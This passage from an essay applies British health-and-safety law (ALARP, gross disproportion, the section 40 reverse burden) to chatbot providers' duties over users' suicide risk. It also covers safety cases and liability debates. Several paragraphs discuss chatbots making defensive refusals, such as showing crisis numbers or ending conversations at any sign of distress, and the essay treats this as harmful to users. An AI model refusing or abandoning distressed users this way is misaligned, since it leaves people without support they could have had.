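A higher added risk raises the limit directly and also justifies a higher factor, which raises it further. Moving from the top row at factor 2 to the bottom row at factor 10 multiplies the risk by 100 and the limit by 500. The value placed on a life has little effect on the limit by comparison. Removing the whole financial part of HSE's figure would raise the break-even at factor 2 only from 2.2 deaths to 3.0. The calculation doesn't apply to an added risk above 1 in 10,000, because the provider then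 has to reduce the risk or stop exposing those users to it.

The table counts only deaths to which the chatbot would have contributed. This further assumption, which concerns law as well as fact, can matter even more. A reviewer who calls an ambulance may save someone whose crisis had nothing to do with the chatbot. If the 15,000 people each had a yearly risk of 1 in 200 without the chatbot, about 75 would still die each year. Preventing 3% of those deaths would be enough to justify the review team at factor 2.

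Under the UKOPA checklist, an assessor counts every reduction in risk to the public, including risks the measure was not designed for. However, section 3 of the 1974 Act covers risks from the employer's own undertaking, and a provider could fairly reply that it has no duty to rescue everyone who uses its product. Counting only reductions in the risks that come from the provider's undertaking seems to fit the duty better. An assessor should still report both figures, because a regulator deciding what regulations should require would want the wider one.

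A provider that wants to leave a measure out has to show that its conclusion still holds under reasonable changes in the inputs. According to the UKOPA checklist, some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. Unless the provider has already used the extreme value, a cost that exceeds the limit by less than the uncertainty is not a compelling reason to refuse. In the middle row of the table, £10m is about six times the limit at factor 10. That margin would be convincing if the added risk were uncertain by a factor of three, but not if the risk could plausibly be ten times higher.

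A provider doesn't have to adopt every safeguard whose benefit is unknown. Under the withdrawn HSE note, inspectors applied the precautionary principle when they had evidence of possible serious harm, or a plausible account of how it could arise, and the science was too uncertain to rule a measure out. The duty-holder then had to adopt measures that looked reasonable on their face. Sending a flagged conversation to a trained reviewer probably qualifies, but hiring a person to read every conversation does not.

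The assessor also has to weigh each safeguard separately. Suppose a £0.5m risk classifier would prevent 1.5 deaths a year, and adding a £10m review team would prevent another 0.3. Together they would cost £10.5m and prevent 1.8 deaths a year, which justifies spending only £8.2m at a factor of 2. A provider that presented them as a package could therefore reject both, even though the classifier alone would justify spending up to £6.8m and the provider could not defend leaving it out.

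### What a provider may count as a cost

Engineering costs are the simplest to count. A provider can include the cost of building, running and maintaining a safeguard, and of training staff. UKOPA (2006), a set of slides for a meeting of pipeline operators, lists similar costs. The UKOPA checklist excludes "gold plating", meaning anything beyond what the safeguard needs to work. If a provider rebuilds its whole moderation system and uses most of it to catch spam, it can count only the cost of the part needed to reduce self-harm risk.

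Lost revenue also counts as a cost, within limits. A plant that shuts down to fit a valve can count the production it loses, but if it can sell the same output later, it can count little more than the interest on the delay. A month of unsold chatbot subscriptions is mostly a real loss, because nobody will pay later for a month that has passed. But if that loss is what makes a safeguard look too expensive, the duty-holder has to show that better timing would not change the result. A provider that releases a new model every few months could usually add the safeguard to the next release.

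Continuing losses are harder to assess. The checklist allows a duty-holder to count production permanently lost because of a measure. A companion app might lose subscribers if its characters stopped begging users to stay, but some of that lost revenue would have come from the hazard itself. The checklist makes no exception for such income, so a provider may include it, but an assessor should list it separately. Before accepting the result, a regulator ought to know whether a safeguard failed the test only because dependent users spend so much.

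Under HSE's checklist, a duty-holder can count only its own costs, so users' loss of privacy is left out. That seems wrong for a measure that lets strangers read private conversations. The Ministry of Defence (2019) takes a broader approach for its own activities, counting lost defence capability as a cost as well as money. This is only a partial precedent for a chatbot provider, because the Ministry itself suffers the loss of capability, whereas users suffer the loss of privacy.

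Privacy can still affect the result in two ways. Data protection law may forbid a form of monitoring, regardless of how its cost compares with the risk it removes. People who know that staff may read their messages may also disclose less, which reduces the number of deaths the safeguard prevents. Any remaining intrusion needs a separate judgement, because putting an invented price on it would hide a disagreement about values inside the total.

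### When a safeguard takes support away

Some measures reduce one person's risk by increasing another's. The withdrawn HSE note gives the example of a site that replaces a large tank of a dangerous substance with drums. People living nearby become safer, but the workers who change the drums face a new risk. HSE subtracts this new risk from the benefit, as far as the duty-holder controls it. Reviewers who read about suicide all day are in a similar position to the drum workers, so a provider should count the effect on their health.

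Users who lose support belong in the calculation for the same reason. If *T* is the number of deaths that the safeguard causes by removing support, the provider may leave it out only if

*C* − *S* > *k* × *V* × (*N* − *T*)

The position of *T* matters because the disproportion factor applies to it. Suppose a £10m measure prevents three deaths a year and causes two. The net benefit is one death prevented, which justifies spending up to £6.8m at a disproportion factor of 3, so the provider may leave the measure out. If the assessor instead added the two deaths to the cost at £2.264m each, the cost would be £14.5m against a limit of £20.4m, and the provider would have to adopt the measure. This would give the lives of people the chatbot helps a third of the weight given to the lives the measure saves.

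The best-known evidence that *T* might be large is the Replika survey by Maples and colleagues, in which 30 of 1,006 student users credited the app with averting suicide. They weren't asked about this directly, so others may have had the same experience without mentioning it. But the survey included only existing users and had no comparison group.

A provider cannot treat that 3% as the share of users who would otherwise have died. Among a million users, it would mean 30,000 lives saved, but about 110 people in a million die by suicide each year in England and Wales. Lonely students may be at higher risk than average, but not 270 times the average. Most of the 30 would almost certainly have survived without Replika, even if it helped them at the time.

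The survey is still a good reason to be cautious about measures that remove a companion altogether. If an assessor cannot tell whether closing the app to lonely adults would prevent more deaths than it caused, *N* − *T* may be negative, and the formula cannot require closure, however little it costs. The survey gives almost no reason to oppose a classifier or a safer reply, because the user keeps the companion.

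Providers may also argue that users would only move to a more dangerous rival, and some users probably would. But the withdrawn note counted transferred risk only to the extent that the duty-holder controlled it, and a provider doesn't control its rivals. That limit is also practical, because if every companion app could excuse itself by pointing to a worse one, none would have to improve.

### Why a poor provider gets no discount

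A start-up can't justify leaving out a safeguard by saying that it has no money. In *R v Howe and Son (Engineers) Ltd*, the Court of Appeal held that a company's size and financial strength do not affect the degree of care it owes. Otherwise, the court reasoned, employees of a small firm could face more danger than those of a large one. The same reasoning applies to a teenager who chooses a small companion app.

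Elliott and Appleby, a barrister and a solicitor writing in a safety trade magazine, would make an exception for public bodies, because Parliament sets the health service's budget and safety law should not require the service to spend money it does not have. A commercial chatbot provider cannot make this argument, because it can raise its prices, find investors or withdraw the product.

Small providers sometimes have a lighter burden, but only because they have fewer users to protect. In the earlier comparison, a rival with 100,000 users faced 0.03 expected deaths a year, against the larger company's three. If a £10m safeguard halved both figures, it would justify spending about £340,000 at the rival and £34m at the larger company, using a factor of 10. Neither amount depends on the company's wealth, so a rich company need not buy a safeguard that fails the test. Character.AI's filing for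 Chapter 11 in October 2026 would likewise not have excused it from a safeguard that passed.

### Whether the disproportion has to be "gross"

Any factor above 1 rests on the word "gross", which comes from Lord Justice Asquith's judgment in *Edwards*. Some lawyers think the word has too much influence. Elliott and Appleby point out that Asquith had too little evidence to compare risk with sacrifice, so the gross disproportion test did not decide the case.

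Five years later, the House of Lords, then the highest court, considered a very similar accident in *Marshall Appellant; and Gotham Co. Ld. Respondents* (1954), usually called *Marshall v Gotham*. Part of a mine roof fell because of a slickenside, a smooth surface hidden in the rock. The company had tapped the roof to find loose material but had not propped it. It had to make the roof secure so far as was reasonably practicable, and the Lords decided that it had. Lord Reid gave weight to the rarity of the danger, the considerable expense of props, and the incomplete protection and false sense of security they would have given. A helpline banner above an otherwise unsafe conversation could give a similar false sense of security.

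According to Elliott and Appleby, none of the judges in *Marshall* used the phrase "gross disproportion", although two referred to Asquith's judgment. Lord Oaksey asked whether the time, trouble and expense of a precaution were "disproportionate to the risk involved". Lord Reid thought it enough to say that a practicable precaution must be taken unless taking it would be unreasonable in all the circumstances.

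The sharpest criticism of the gross disproportion test came from Lord Mance, who called it "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording" in the UK Supreme Court case *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011). Workers in the knitting industry had lost some of their hearing, and the court had to decide whether their employers should have protected them from noise that official guidance then treated as acceptable. The employers won by three votes to two, and both dissenting judges referred to the test.

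*Baker* left the test in place. Woods (2011) explains in *Case Comment* that the employers won because the court judged safety by the knowledge and standards of the time, and a 1972 code of practice had set a higher noise limit. Two companies that understood the danger better than the rest had to act about five years earlier. A provider that learns from its own logs of a hazard its competitors cannot see should expect similar treatment.

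Elliott and Appleby would go further than Lord Mance. They argue that a criminal conviction should require a worse failure than a civil claim, so they suggest valuing a prevented death in criminal cases at about a third of the usual figure, a disproportion factor of one third. The £10m safeguard would then have to prevent 13 deaths a year. Their starting point is sensible, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The criminal standard of proof concerns how sure a court must be of the facts, so it doesn't justify letting companies omit precautions that are worth more than they cost.

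HSE and industry still use the gross disproportion test. In January 2026 the pipeline operators updated the fatality value and worked examples in UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026). The pressure for change comes mainly from the nuclear industry. In November 2025 a government taskforce recommended basing the test on what is proportionate. The law firm Burges Salmon describes the terms of that recommendation as substantively identical to its own submission.

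The UK government has not gone quite that far. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), published in March, it noted that the law does not define "grossly disproportionate" and promised a statutory definition for nuclear employers by the end of the year. By late September the wider programme was running late. An analysis reported in Wangmo's *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026) found significant progress on only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations. Policy Exchange's *Fingleton Review Comment* (2025) records that the Prime Minister had pledged to extend the taskforce's approach to other infrastructure. None of this would bind a chatbot provider, but a court might look at the new definition if it had to interpret the same words elsewhere.

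Section 18 of Australia's Work Health and Safety Act 2011 defines "reasonably practicable" by listing what to weigh: how likely the harm is, how serious it would be, what the duty-holder knows or ought to know, and which suitable precautions are available. Only after assessing the risk and the ways of reducing it does the duty-holder consider whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. This test keeps the word "grossly", which Lord Mance disliked, but makes it one consideration among several. The order is useful in Britain too, because a provider that starts with its budget may never list the safeguards it decided it could not afford.

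A British assessor should also calculate the result at a factor of 1. If the safeguard is worth its cost at that factor, the argument over "gross" doesn't affect the conclusion, and the provider should adopt it. If it passes only at a factor of 2 or more, the assessor should state that the conclusion depends on HSE's reading of the law.

### Whether the numbers are worth having

The obvious objection is that the calculation makes a guess look precise. HSE reports considerable uncertainty in its appraisal values, which cover accidents and illness at work, not suicide. The calculation multiplies one of these values by a disputed factor and an unknown number of deaths. The provider usually does the calculation and has a reason to prefer a low result.

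With a break-even figure, the assessor only has to judge whether a safeguard could plausibly prevent enough deaths to justify its cost, not estimate how many it would prevent. The two-stage classifier costed earlier would cost $600,000 a year, or about £460,000 at $1.30 to the pound. To break even, it would have to prevent one death every ten years at factor 2, or one every 49 years at factor 10. Few people would doubt that it could do so on a service with millions of users.

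At the other extreme, suppose the provider employed people to read every conversation. If each of 10 million users produced ten minutes of reading a week, the work would take about 44,000 staff and cost £1.8bn a year. Even at a disproportion factor of 10, the safeguard would have to prevent 79 deaths a year to count as reasonably practicable, compared with three added deaths in the earlier example. The assessor can therefore reject it without a precise estimate of the added risk.

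The reply is much weaker for the £10m review team. Nobody can say whether the team would prevent 0.44 deaths a year or 2.2, so the assessor can calculate the break-even figure but can't tell whether the team would reach it. The figure also depends on the value and the factor, and halving either doubles the number of deaths the team must prevent. Where a measure falls in this middle range, the provider should consider paying for better evidence.

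*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, the paper on complex models in industry mentioned earlier, offers a way to decide how much to pay for a safeguard. Several of its co-authors are affiliated with HSE. Its example is software that looks for faults in X-ray images of welds. The researchers tested the software on 246 images and compared three arrangements: an inspector who checks every image, at £350 each; the software alone; and software that passes apparently serious faults to an inspector.

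For sound welds, the combination was cheapest, at about £44 an image. For faulty ones, the inspector alone was cheapest, because the software sometimes missed faults that could lead to an expensive failure. With an equal mix of faults, the combination was best overall if more than about 84.5% of the welds were sound. Human review of flagged chatbot conversations likewise saves much work when danger is rare, but the reviewers never see the cases the detector missed.

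The researchers then calculated that, for 100 images of welds with one serious fault, it would be worth paying at most £5,107 to learn the software's true reliability. They treat the model's risk as ALARP once further testing would cost more than it is worth. This is in effect a disproportion factor of 1, which is less strict than HSE's usual test.

The same method works for a chatbot. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that a safeguard costing £10m a year would prevent six deaths a year, and otherwise it would prevent none. On average it prevents 1.5, so at factor 3 the provider only just has to adopt it. A trial that settled whether it works would have a three-in-four chance of saving the provider £10m a year, so the trial is worth up to £7.5m for each year the safeguard would have run. At factor 1 the provider would leave the safeguard out, and the trial would be worth only about £0.9m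 a year. The stricter test therefore gives a provider a much stronger financial reason to find out whether its safeguards work.

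## Show that enough has been done, and settle who must show it

If a provider went without the £10m review team and the evidence on whether it had done enough was evenly balanced, the court's decision would depend on who had the burden of proof. In a prosecution under the 1974 Act, the provider would have to prove that it had done enough, but under most of the laws that apply to chatbots, the regulator or the bereaved family must prove that it had not.

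### Section 40 and the reverse burden

In English criminal law the prosecution must normally prove every part of an offence beyond reasonable doubt. *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, Section 40* (1974) makes an exception, which lawyers call a reverse burden. If someone is charged with failing to do something so far as was reasonably practicable, "it shall be for the accused to prove" that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

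Soon after the Act passed, an MP asked the government to move the burden of proof to the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused because defendants "will already have considered" which precautions were practicable (Hansard, 1975). The Coal Board had lost its case under the older mining law because its officials had not considered this.

HSE's *Proving the offence*, a guide for its enforcement staff, distinguishes two kinds of burden. A defendant with an "evidential" burden only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it. A defendant with a "legal" burden has to persuade the court that the point is more likely true than not. CMS's *Health and safety prosecutions*, a law firm's note, describes a Crown Court ruling that section 40 imposes only an evidential burden. The Court of Appeal decided in *Davies v HSE* (2002) that it imposes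 a legal burden.

The difference matters most when the evidence is weak. Suppose a jury thinks there is a 40% chance that the review team's cost would have been grossly disproportionate. Under section 40 it must convict, because the provider had to show that the chance was more than 50%. If the prosecution had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the cost would not have been grossly disproportionate, the same jury would have to acquit.

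Davies ran a plant hire firm, and a reversing JCB had crushed one of his subcontractors. The Court of Appeal accepted that section 40 lets a jury convict someone despite a reasonable doubt, and that the state must justify this. It gave five reasons for upholding the rule, which the Court of Appeal's *AH Ltd & Anor, R. v* (2021) summarises:

- People who choose to run a regulated business accept the controls that come with it.
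- The prosecution must still prove that the defendant owed a duty and exposed someone to a risk.
- The facts that support the defence are within the defendant's knowledge.
- Without the rule, trials would concentrate on what the regulator thought the defendant should have done. In complicated cases, only the defendant might have the expertise to know.
- The defendant did not face prison.

The fifth reason no longer holds, because since 2009 an individual can go to prison for up to two years. Albion Chambers' *Health & Safety bulletin* (2010) suggested that defence lawyers use this to reopen *Davies*. AH Ltd, a care home company, tried this after a resident died of burns from scalding bath water. Its lawyers also argued that reasonable practicability is part of the offence and not a defence, that both sides now call experts on it, and that prosecutors prove dangerous driving without shifting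 the burden of proof to the defendant.

The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal. The House of Lords had approved *Davies* when the law already allowed prison sentences, and the court considered itself bound by that, so it didn't need to answer most of the arguments on their merits. The best of them is the comparison with dangerous driving. It is weaker for chatbots because jurors know from experience what careful driving looks like, but few would know how sensitive a risk classifier could have been.

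### What the prosecution still has to prove

The House of Lords gave that approval in *R v Chargot* (2008), and also held that the prosecution has little to prove first. A dumper truck driver had died with no witnesses, and nobody established how the accident happened. CMS's *R v Chargot* notes that he had no seat belt on and that the companies had done no risk assessment. The defendants wanted the prosecution to identify exactly what they had done wrong. The Lords held that sections 2 and 3 prescribe the result that people are not exposed to risk. Once the prosecution proves that the defendant did not achieve that result, the defendant has to show that it could not reasonably have done more.

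The risk has to be real, not "trivial or fanciful". Lord Hope gave the example of a headmaster whose conviction the Court of Appeal had set aside. A pupil had fallen from a playground step, and the school had exposed him only to the ordinary risks of life.

Causation is not part of the offence. In *EGS Ltd, R. v* (2009), a nine-year-old boy had leaned through a gap beside some electric gates and pressed the exit button, and the opening gates crushed him. The trial judge stopped the case against the company that had fitted the electrical parts, partly because he saw no connection between its conduct and the accident. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision, holding that the prosecution only had to prove that the company had exposed people to a material risk. The company's evidence that installers commonly put the button there did not justify stopping the case either.

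Two companies challenged that reading in 2011, in *R v Tangerine Confectionery and Veolia*. *Sweet tangerine* (McManus and Balysz, 2011) describes the result as a slight softening. Courts now consider whether anyone could have foreseen the danger when deciding if a risk existed, but they look only at the general danger, not at how the accident happened. Veal's *Controlled risks* quotes the judge, who described the duty as one "to think deliberately about things which are not obvious".

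If section 3 applies to chatbots, a prosecutor would not have to prove that a chatbot caused a suicide, which is close to impossible. But a death would prove much less than it does in a factory, because many users who die by suicide would have died without the chatbot. Lord Hope said that the facts usually speak for themselves when someone is injured at work, but that under section 3 the prosecution may have to show how the defendant's activities affected the injured person. For a chatbot, the prosecution would probably need transcripts in which the replies encouraged self-harm or ignored a disclosure.

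The provider would compare itself with the headmaster and say that despair is one of the ordinary risks of life. Veolia made a similar argument after a lorry hit its van, killing a worker who was picking litter beside a dual carriageway. The company blamed the driving, but it lost because it had sent people to work next to fast traffic. A provider that offers a companion to lonely people is in a comparable position if the companion's replies make their situation more dangerous.

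HSE advises its prosecutors not to rely on the reverse burden alone. As part of their own case, they should present evidence of what the defendant could have done, since they may not get another chance. A provider should therefore expect prosecutors to list specific safeguards it could have used, and its competitors' products would be an obvious place to find them.

### Who has to prove what under the other laws

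Codes of practice have different effects under the 1974 Act and the Online Safety Act. If an employer breaks an Approved Code under the 1974 Act, a court treats this as proof of a breach unless the employer shows that it met the requirement in another way. Under the Online Safety Act, following Ofcom's code counts as compliance, but departing from it is not in itself a breach. A provider that departs from the code must keep a written record of which measures it left out, what it did instead and how that satisfies the duty. Before fining a provider, Ofcom must notify it, consider its reply and be satisfied that it broke the law.

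How much this protects users depends on the code. At the Communications and Digital Committee's November hearing, the former minister Damian Collins said Ofcom had denied that platforms must scan proactively for illegal content. He thought the Act's duty to prevent access to such content clearly required it. If a future code for chatbots were equally narrow, a provider could comply without looking for conversations in which its model had encouraged self-harm.

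In an American civil suit, the plaintiff must show that the product was probably defective or the company probably negligent, and that this probably caused the death. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, with some exceptions. Plaintiffs can demand internal documents, but usually only if the claim survives the company's first attempts to have it dismissed.

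The EU's new Product Liability Directive lies between these systems. It came into force in December 2024 but covers only products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. So in early December it did not yet apply to any chatbot. Existing products stay under the 1985 rules, but a chatbot may not count as an existing product for long if its provider keeps replacing the model. The directive does not apply in Great Britain, but a British provider could face claims in the EU if it has customers there.

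Claimants under the directive still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but it helps them in several ways:

- Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect, the court presumes the causal link.
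- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes the defect, the link or both, once the claimant shows that they are likely.

The company can rebut each presumption. The directive also covers software that people use over the internet, which avoids the British problem of whether a chatbot in a browser is a product. But its preamble excludes mere information, such as the content of an e-book. A provider could argue that a harmful reply is information, and a family could answer that the defect is in the system that produced it. No court has decided the question, because the directive does not yet apply.

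| Law | What the other side must prove | What the provider must prove |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 Act, section 3 (if it applies) | That the provider exposed people to a material risk, beyond reasonable doubt | That doing more was not reasonably practicable, on the balance of probabilities |
| Online Safety Act | Ofcom must be satisfied of a breach | Nothing further if it followed the code. Otherwise it must explain its alternative |
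| US civil suit | Defect or negligence, and causation, as more likely than not | Usually nothing, unless it raises a defence of its own |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Defect, damage and causation, with the help of presumptions | The opposite, where a presumption applies |

### The argument from who holds the data

The strongest reason in *Davies* for reversing the burden of proof is that the defendant knows the facts. This applies even more to a chatbot provider than to a plant hire firm. A bereaved family may have one person's conversations, if they can unlock the phone. The provider knows how many other users had similar conversations, how its classifier scored them, and which safeguards its staff proposed and dropped. It may also have tested two versions of a reply on thousands of people and recorded what they did next.

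AH Ltd's lawyers replied that HSE has enough power to investigate for itself. That is a fair argument for a care home, where an inspector can walk in and test a valve, but it is less convincing for a company whose records and engineers are in California.

A harder objection is that nobody knows some of the important facts. No provider knows how many deaths a review team would prevent, and section 40 would make providers bear the consequences of not knowing. But a large provider is usually the only organisation that could find out, for example by introducing the team for a random half of its users first. A small companion app with 150 users in danger could not learn much that way, so the argument for applying section 40 to small companies is weaker.

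The company that deals with the user may also know less about the risks than the model's developer. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights criticises large developers for passing liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems, which often have fewer resources and are worse placed to spot risks. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. For a companion app built on another company's model, the developer would answer for how the model behaves over a long conversation, and the app's maker for the persona, the system prompt and the monitoring. Until the law does this, the app's maker can ask for test results before signing a contract, and choose another model if the developer refuses.

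### What the provider's case would contain

Safety engineers already set out this kind of proof in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. No law requires one for a consumer chatbot, but a provider that had to satisfy section 40 would need most of the same material.

| Part | What the provider writes down |
|---|---|
| Scope | The product, model version, system prompt, users and countries that the case covers |
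| Hazards | Each way a conversation could add to the risk, including slow ones such as dependence |
| Risk estimate | A range for the added risk to the most exposed group, and for total deaths |
| Safeguards adopted | What each one does, and how much it adds to the others |
| Options rejected | What else the provider considered, its cost and benefit, and the reason for leaving it out |
| Test evidence | Results with sample sizes and denominators, and who judged the replies |
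| Residual risk | What remains, and which users bear it |
| Owner | A named senior person who signs the case and has the power to delay a release |

The list of rejected options is the most important part because section 40 requires the accused to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Even a long description of what it did cannot prove that. The owner also has a personal reason to take the list seriously, because under section 37 of the Act a director commits an offence too if the company's offence results from the director's consent, connivance or neglect. AH Ltd's director was facing trial with the company.

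AI researchers have been drafting safety cases since about 2024, mostly for catastrophic risks such as help with weapons. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares these drafts with safety cases in industries such as nuclear power, which has used them in Britain since 1965. Its main criticism is that the AI versions start too late, because they justify releasing a model on the grounds that tests found nothing wrong with it. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its makers took throughout its design, and the tests are only one step in showing this.

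The same criticism would apply to a companion app. If its developers rewarded the model for keeping people talking, they created a hazard before anyone tested the model's replies to suicidal users. A test just before release might show that the replies were acceptable, but it would not explain why lonely users kept coming back late at night. The case should begin when the company decides what to train the model to do, and continue until it withdraws the product.

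Feakins and colleagues also find claims that rest directly on test results, with no argument connecting the two. One draft supports its claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks this way. A chatbot provider makes the same mistake if it cites only a benchmark score to show that "the model handles crises safely". It also has to explain why the benchmark resembles its users' conversations and why the score is high enough.

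They also warn about "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise for approving whatever the company already planned to do. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has made the related criticism that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence of risk from the start of development. This only partly answers the criticism, because the provider still writes the case and wants to release the product. Paying an outside reviewer to look for flaws in the case would probably help more than a better template.

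### A specimen argument for one safeguard

Suppose the provider with 10 million British users, 15,000 of them in danger, uses the two-stage classifier costed earlier to trigger a helpline banner. It wants to show that it doesn't have to do more. All the figures except the costs are invented.

1. **Claim.** The risk that the app misses a disclosure of suicidal thoughts is as low as reasonably practicable.
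2. **Evidence.** Clinicians found such disclosures in 2,000 real conversations. The classifier flagged 1,700. In 270 of the other 300, the model offered crisis resources by itself. Both failed in 30 conversations, or 1.5%.
3. **Argument.** The classifier and the model tend to miss different things, so most users whom one misses get help through the other. At a failure rate of 1.5%, about 225 of the 15,000 would be offered no help.
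4. **Rejected option.** Running the slower checker on every message would lower the failure rate to 0.5% and reach 150 more people, for about £46m more a year. If the chatbot adds 1 in 10,000 to each person's yearly risk of death, and reaching them removes all of it, this would prevent 0.015 deaths a year. At a disproportion factor of 10, that justifies spending about £340,000.
5. **Residual risk.** The head of safety accepts the remaining failures and will repeat the test whenever the model changes.

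A critic could first question how the provider found the 2,000 conversations. If it used a model similar to its classifier, the sample leaves out disclosures that both models missed, and the true failure rate could be several times higher. The 1.5% is also an average, so the rate could be higher for some groups of users. If 400 of the conversations involved passive suicidal ideation and 24 of the 30 failures were among them, the rate for that group would be 6%.

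The claim also covers only missed disclosures, so the provider needs a separate argument to show that the reply beneath the banner was safe.

The justified spending would be far below £46m even if the provider also counted deaths to which its chatbot would not contribute. If the 150 people each had a 1 in 200 yearly risk of dying from all causes of distress, and reaching them saved everyone who would have died, that would prevent 0.75 deaths a year. At factor 10, this justifies spending about £17m.

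The weakest step is the rejection of the option, because the provider considered only an expensive version. A smaller model at a hundredth of the price might check every message for about £460,000. If it performed as well, its cost would exceed the £340,000 limit by only about a third, which is well within the uncertainty of the figures, so the provider could not confidently call the cost grossly disproportionate. The provider also did not consider having the chatbot ask people who make ambiguous remarks whether they are thinking of suicide, which would cost almost nothing.

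### Evidence before release

None of the British laws described so far clearly requires a chatbot provider to show anyone such a case before release. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs, called for this to change for the most capable models. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, including the lack of safety evidence before release, of independent checks on companies' safety claims, and of any power to restrict or halt a release. The government's AI Security Institute already tests new models, but it is not a regulator, and companies give it access voluntarily. The committee also recommends a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, though its recommendations do not bind the government.

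A rule requiring evidence before release could use a licence or a self-declaration. Under a licence, the provider may not release the product until a regulator approves it, so weak evidence keeps the product off the market. Under self-declaration, the provider states that it has met the standard, releases the product and keeps its evidence on file in case the regulator later asks for it. Britain uses both for medical devices. The maker of a simple low-risk device can usually declare its own conformity, while an independent body must assess riskier ones.

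A licence gives the provider a much stronger reason to produce good evidence, but it could delay repairs. If a regulator had to approve every change, Anthropic would have had to wait to update the system prompt to correct Fable 5's replies about suicide. A workable licence would let providers fix safety faults at once and report them afterwards, but require approval for a new model or a new kind of companion.

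The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concentrates on "frontier" models, the most capable ones. That focus would miss much of the risk of self-harm, because a small company can build a dangerous companion app on an older model. For self-harm, whether a product needs prior approval should depend on its purpose and users as well as the model's capability.

### Whether more liability would make chatbots worse

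Miers and Yeh, in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, argue that holding providers liable would harm the people liability is meant to protect. They say chatbots help people who would otherwise get no help, since nearly half of Americans with a known mental health condition never seek treatment. A provider cannot tell in advance which of these conversations a court will later connect with a death, so its easiest protection against liability is to show a crisis number at any sign of distress or to end the conversation. Miers and Yeh think this can deepen shame and stop people from disclosing more. They also expect liability to discourage investment in detecting suicide risk.

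They suggest considering a legal shield like Section 230, the American law that protects websites from most liability for what their users post. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* recalls that before Section 230, a court held the online service Prodigy responsible for a user's post partly because it moderated its forums, so the safest course for a website was not to moderate at all. Techdirt warns that a provider that tries to help suicidal users may likewise face more liability than one that refuses to talk to them. It adds that about half of the people who die by suicide deny suicidal intent to their doctors in the preceding weeks, so courts cannot reliably determine which conversation caused a death.

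Defensive refusals are a serious worry. A court sees the transcript in which a chatbot said something terrible, but it will almost never see the person who closed the app after an abrupt refusal and told nobody else. A provider that wants to avoid lawsuits will therefore pay more attention to the first kind of harm, even if the second is more common. But there is little evidence that this is already happening. Miers and Yeh rely mainly on how social media companies hid or banned discussion of suicide under regulatory pressure, and no study appears to have measured how liability affects chatbots' replies.

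They also overstate how strict liability usually is, writing as though the law required providers to prevent suicide and made them liable for any conversation later linked to harm. People who sue under California's SB 243 or for negligence still have to show that the provider fell short of its duty. The reasonably practicable test gives a provider no credit for a refusal that makes people less safe, because the provider would have to count the deaths that ending conversations too readily might cause. Techdirt's doubts about causation are a good argument against awarding damages for a particular death, but they hardly affect an offence of exposing people to a risk.

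A more basic problem with the comparison to Section 230 is that the law protects a company that hosts other people's words, whereas a chatbot's provider built the system that writes the reply. One of Techdirt's readers took this objection too far in terms of product liability, arguing that shops would immediately stop selling a physical product that occasionally persuaded people to kill themselves, however useful others found it. People accept medicines with fatal side effects when the benefits are large enough. But the makers of those medicines have to show the benefits first, and blanket immunity would protect the worst companion app as fully as the most careful assistant.

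The concern about investment is partly about who has to prove what. In an American lawsuit, a company's own tests can become the plaintiff's best evidence, so a cynical lawyer might advise the company not to test. Section 40 reverses that incentive, because the provider must prove its defence and would have no evidence without tests. The EU directive has a similar effect when a company refuses to disclose what it knows.

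A narrower protection could meet much of Miers and Yeh's concern. A provider could be presumed to have done enough if it followed a recognised protocol for conversations about suicide and published its results. The protocol would have to require the chatbot to keep talking safely after it offers a helpline. Otherwise, providers would earn the protection through the refusals that Miers and Yeh fear. The presumption should lapse if the provider's own logs show that the protocol is failing.

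## Review the judgement after release, with the Raine case as an example

A provider's judgement that it has done enough applies to one model, one set of users and the evidence available at the time. Any of these can change within weeks of release, so the provider should decide beforehand what would make it reopen the judgement. *Raine v. OpenAI*, the best-known American lawsuit over a chatbot and a suicide, shows how hard it is to tell afterwards when a company should have acted.

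### When to reopen a judgement

HSE expects duty-holders to review new methods of risk control "from time to time", but it calls the idea that they must continually raise standards a fallacy. A new control still has to pass the gross disproportion test. HSE presses for stronger controls when sound evidence shows that a hazard is significantly more dangerous than people thought. If the evidence shows it is significantly less dangerous, HSE accepts weaker controls, as long as the risk is still ALARP.

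For a chatbot, five kinds of change should lead to a review:

- New evidence of harm. In the earlier costing, a tenfold rise in the added risk was enough to make the £10m review team compulsory at factor 10.
- A cheaper or better safeguard. The provider should write beside each rejected option the most it would have had to pay for it, so that somebody looks again when prices fall.
- A changed model, system prompt, persona or memory feature.
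- A new group of users, such as schoolchildren.
- Good practice that a regulator has newly recognised.

A provider also needs a fixed date for the next review in case nobody notices a gradual change.

### What the provider should have known at the time

A court applying the reasonably practicable test judges conduct on what the duty-holder knew or should have known at the time. Lord Justice Asquith required the mine owner to do the weighing before the accident, and the judges in *Baker* looked at the knowledge and standards of the period. A death may therefore justify a new safeguard for future users without proving that the provider breached its duty by not having it earlier. But a provider that failed to look for hazards is still judged on what it should have known, including hazards that other companies had already met and patterns that a reasonable check of its own logs would have found.

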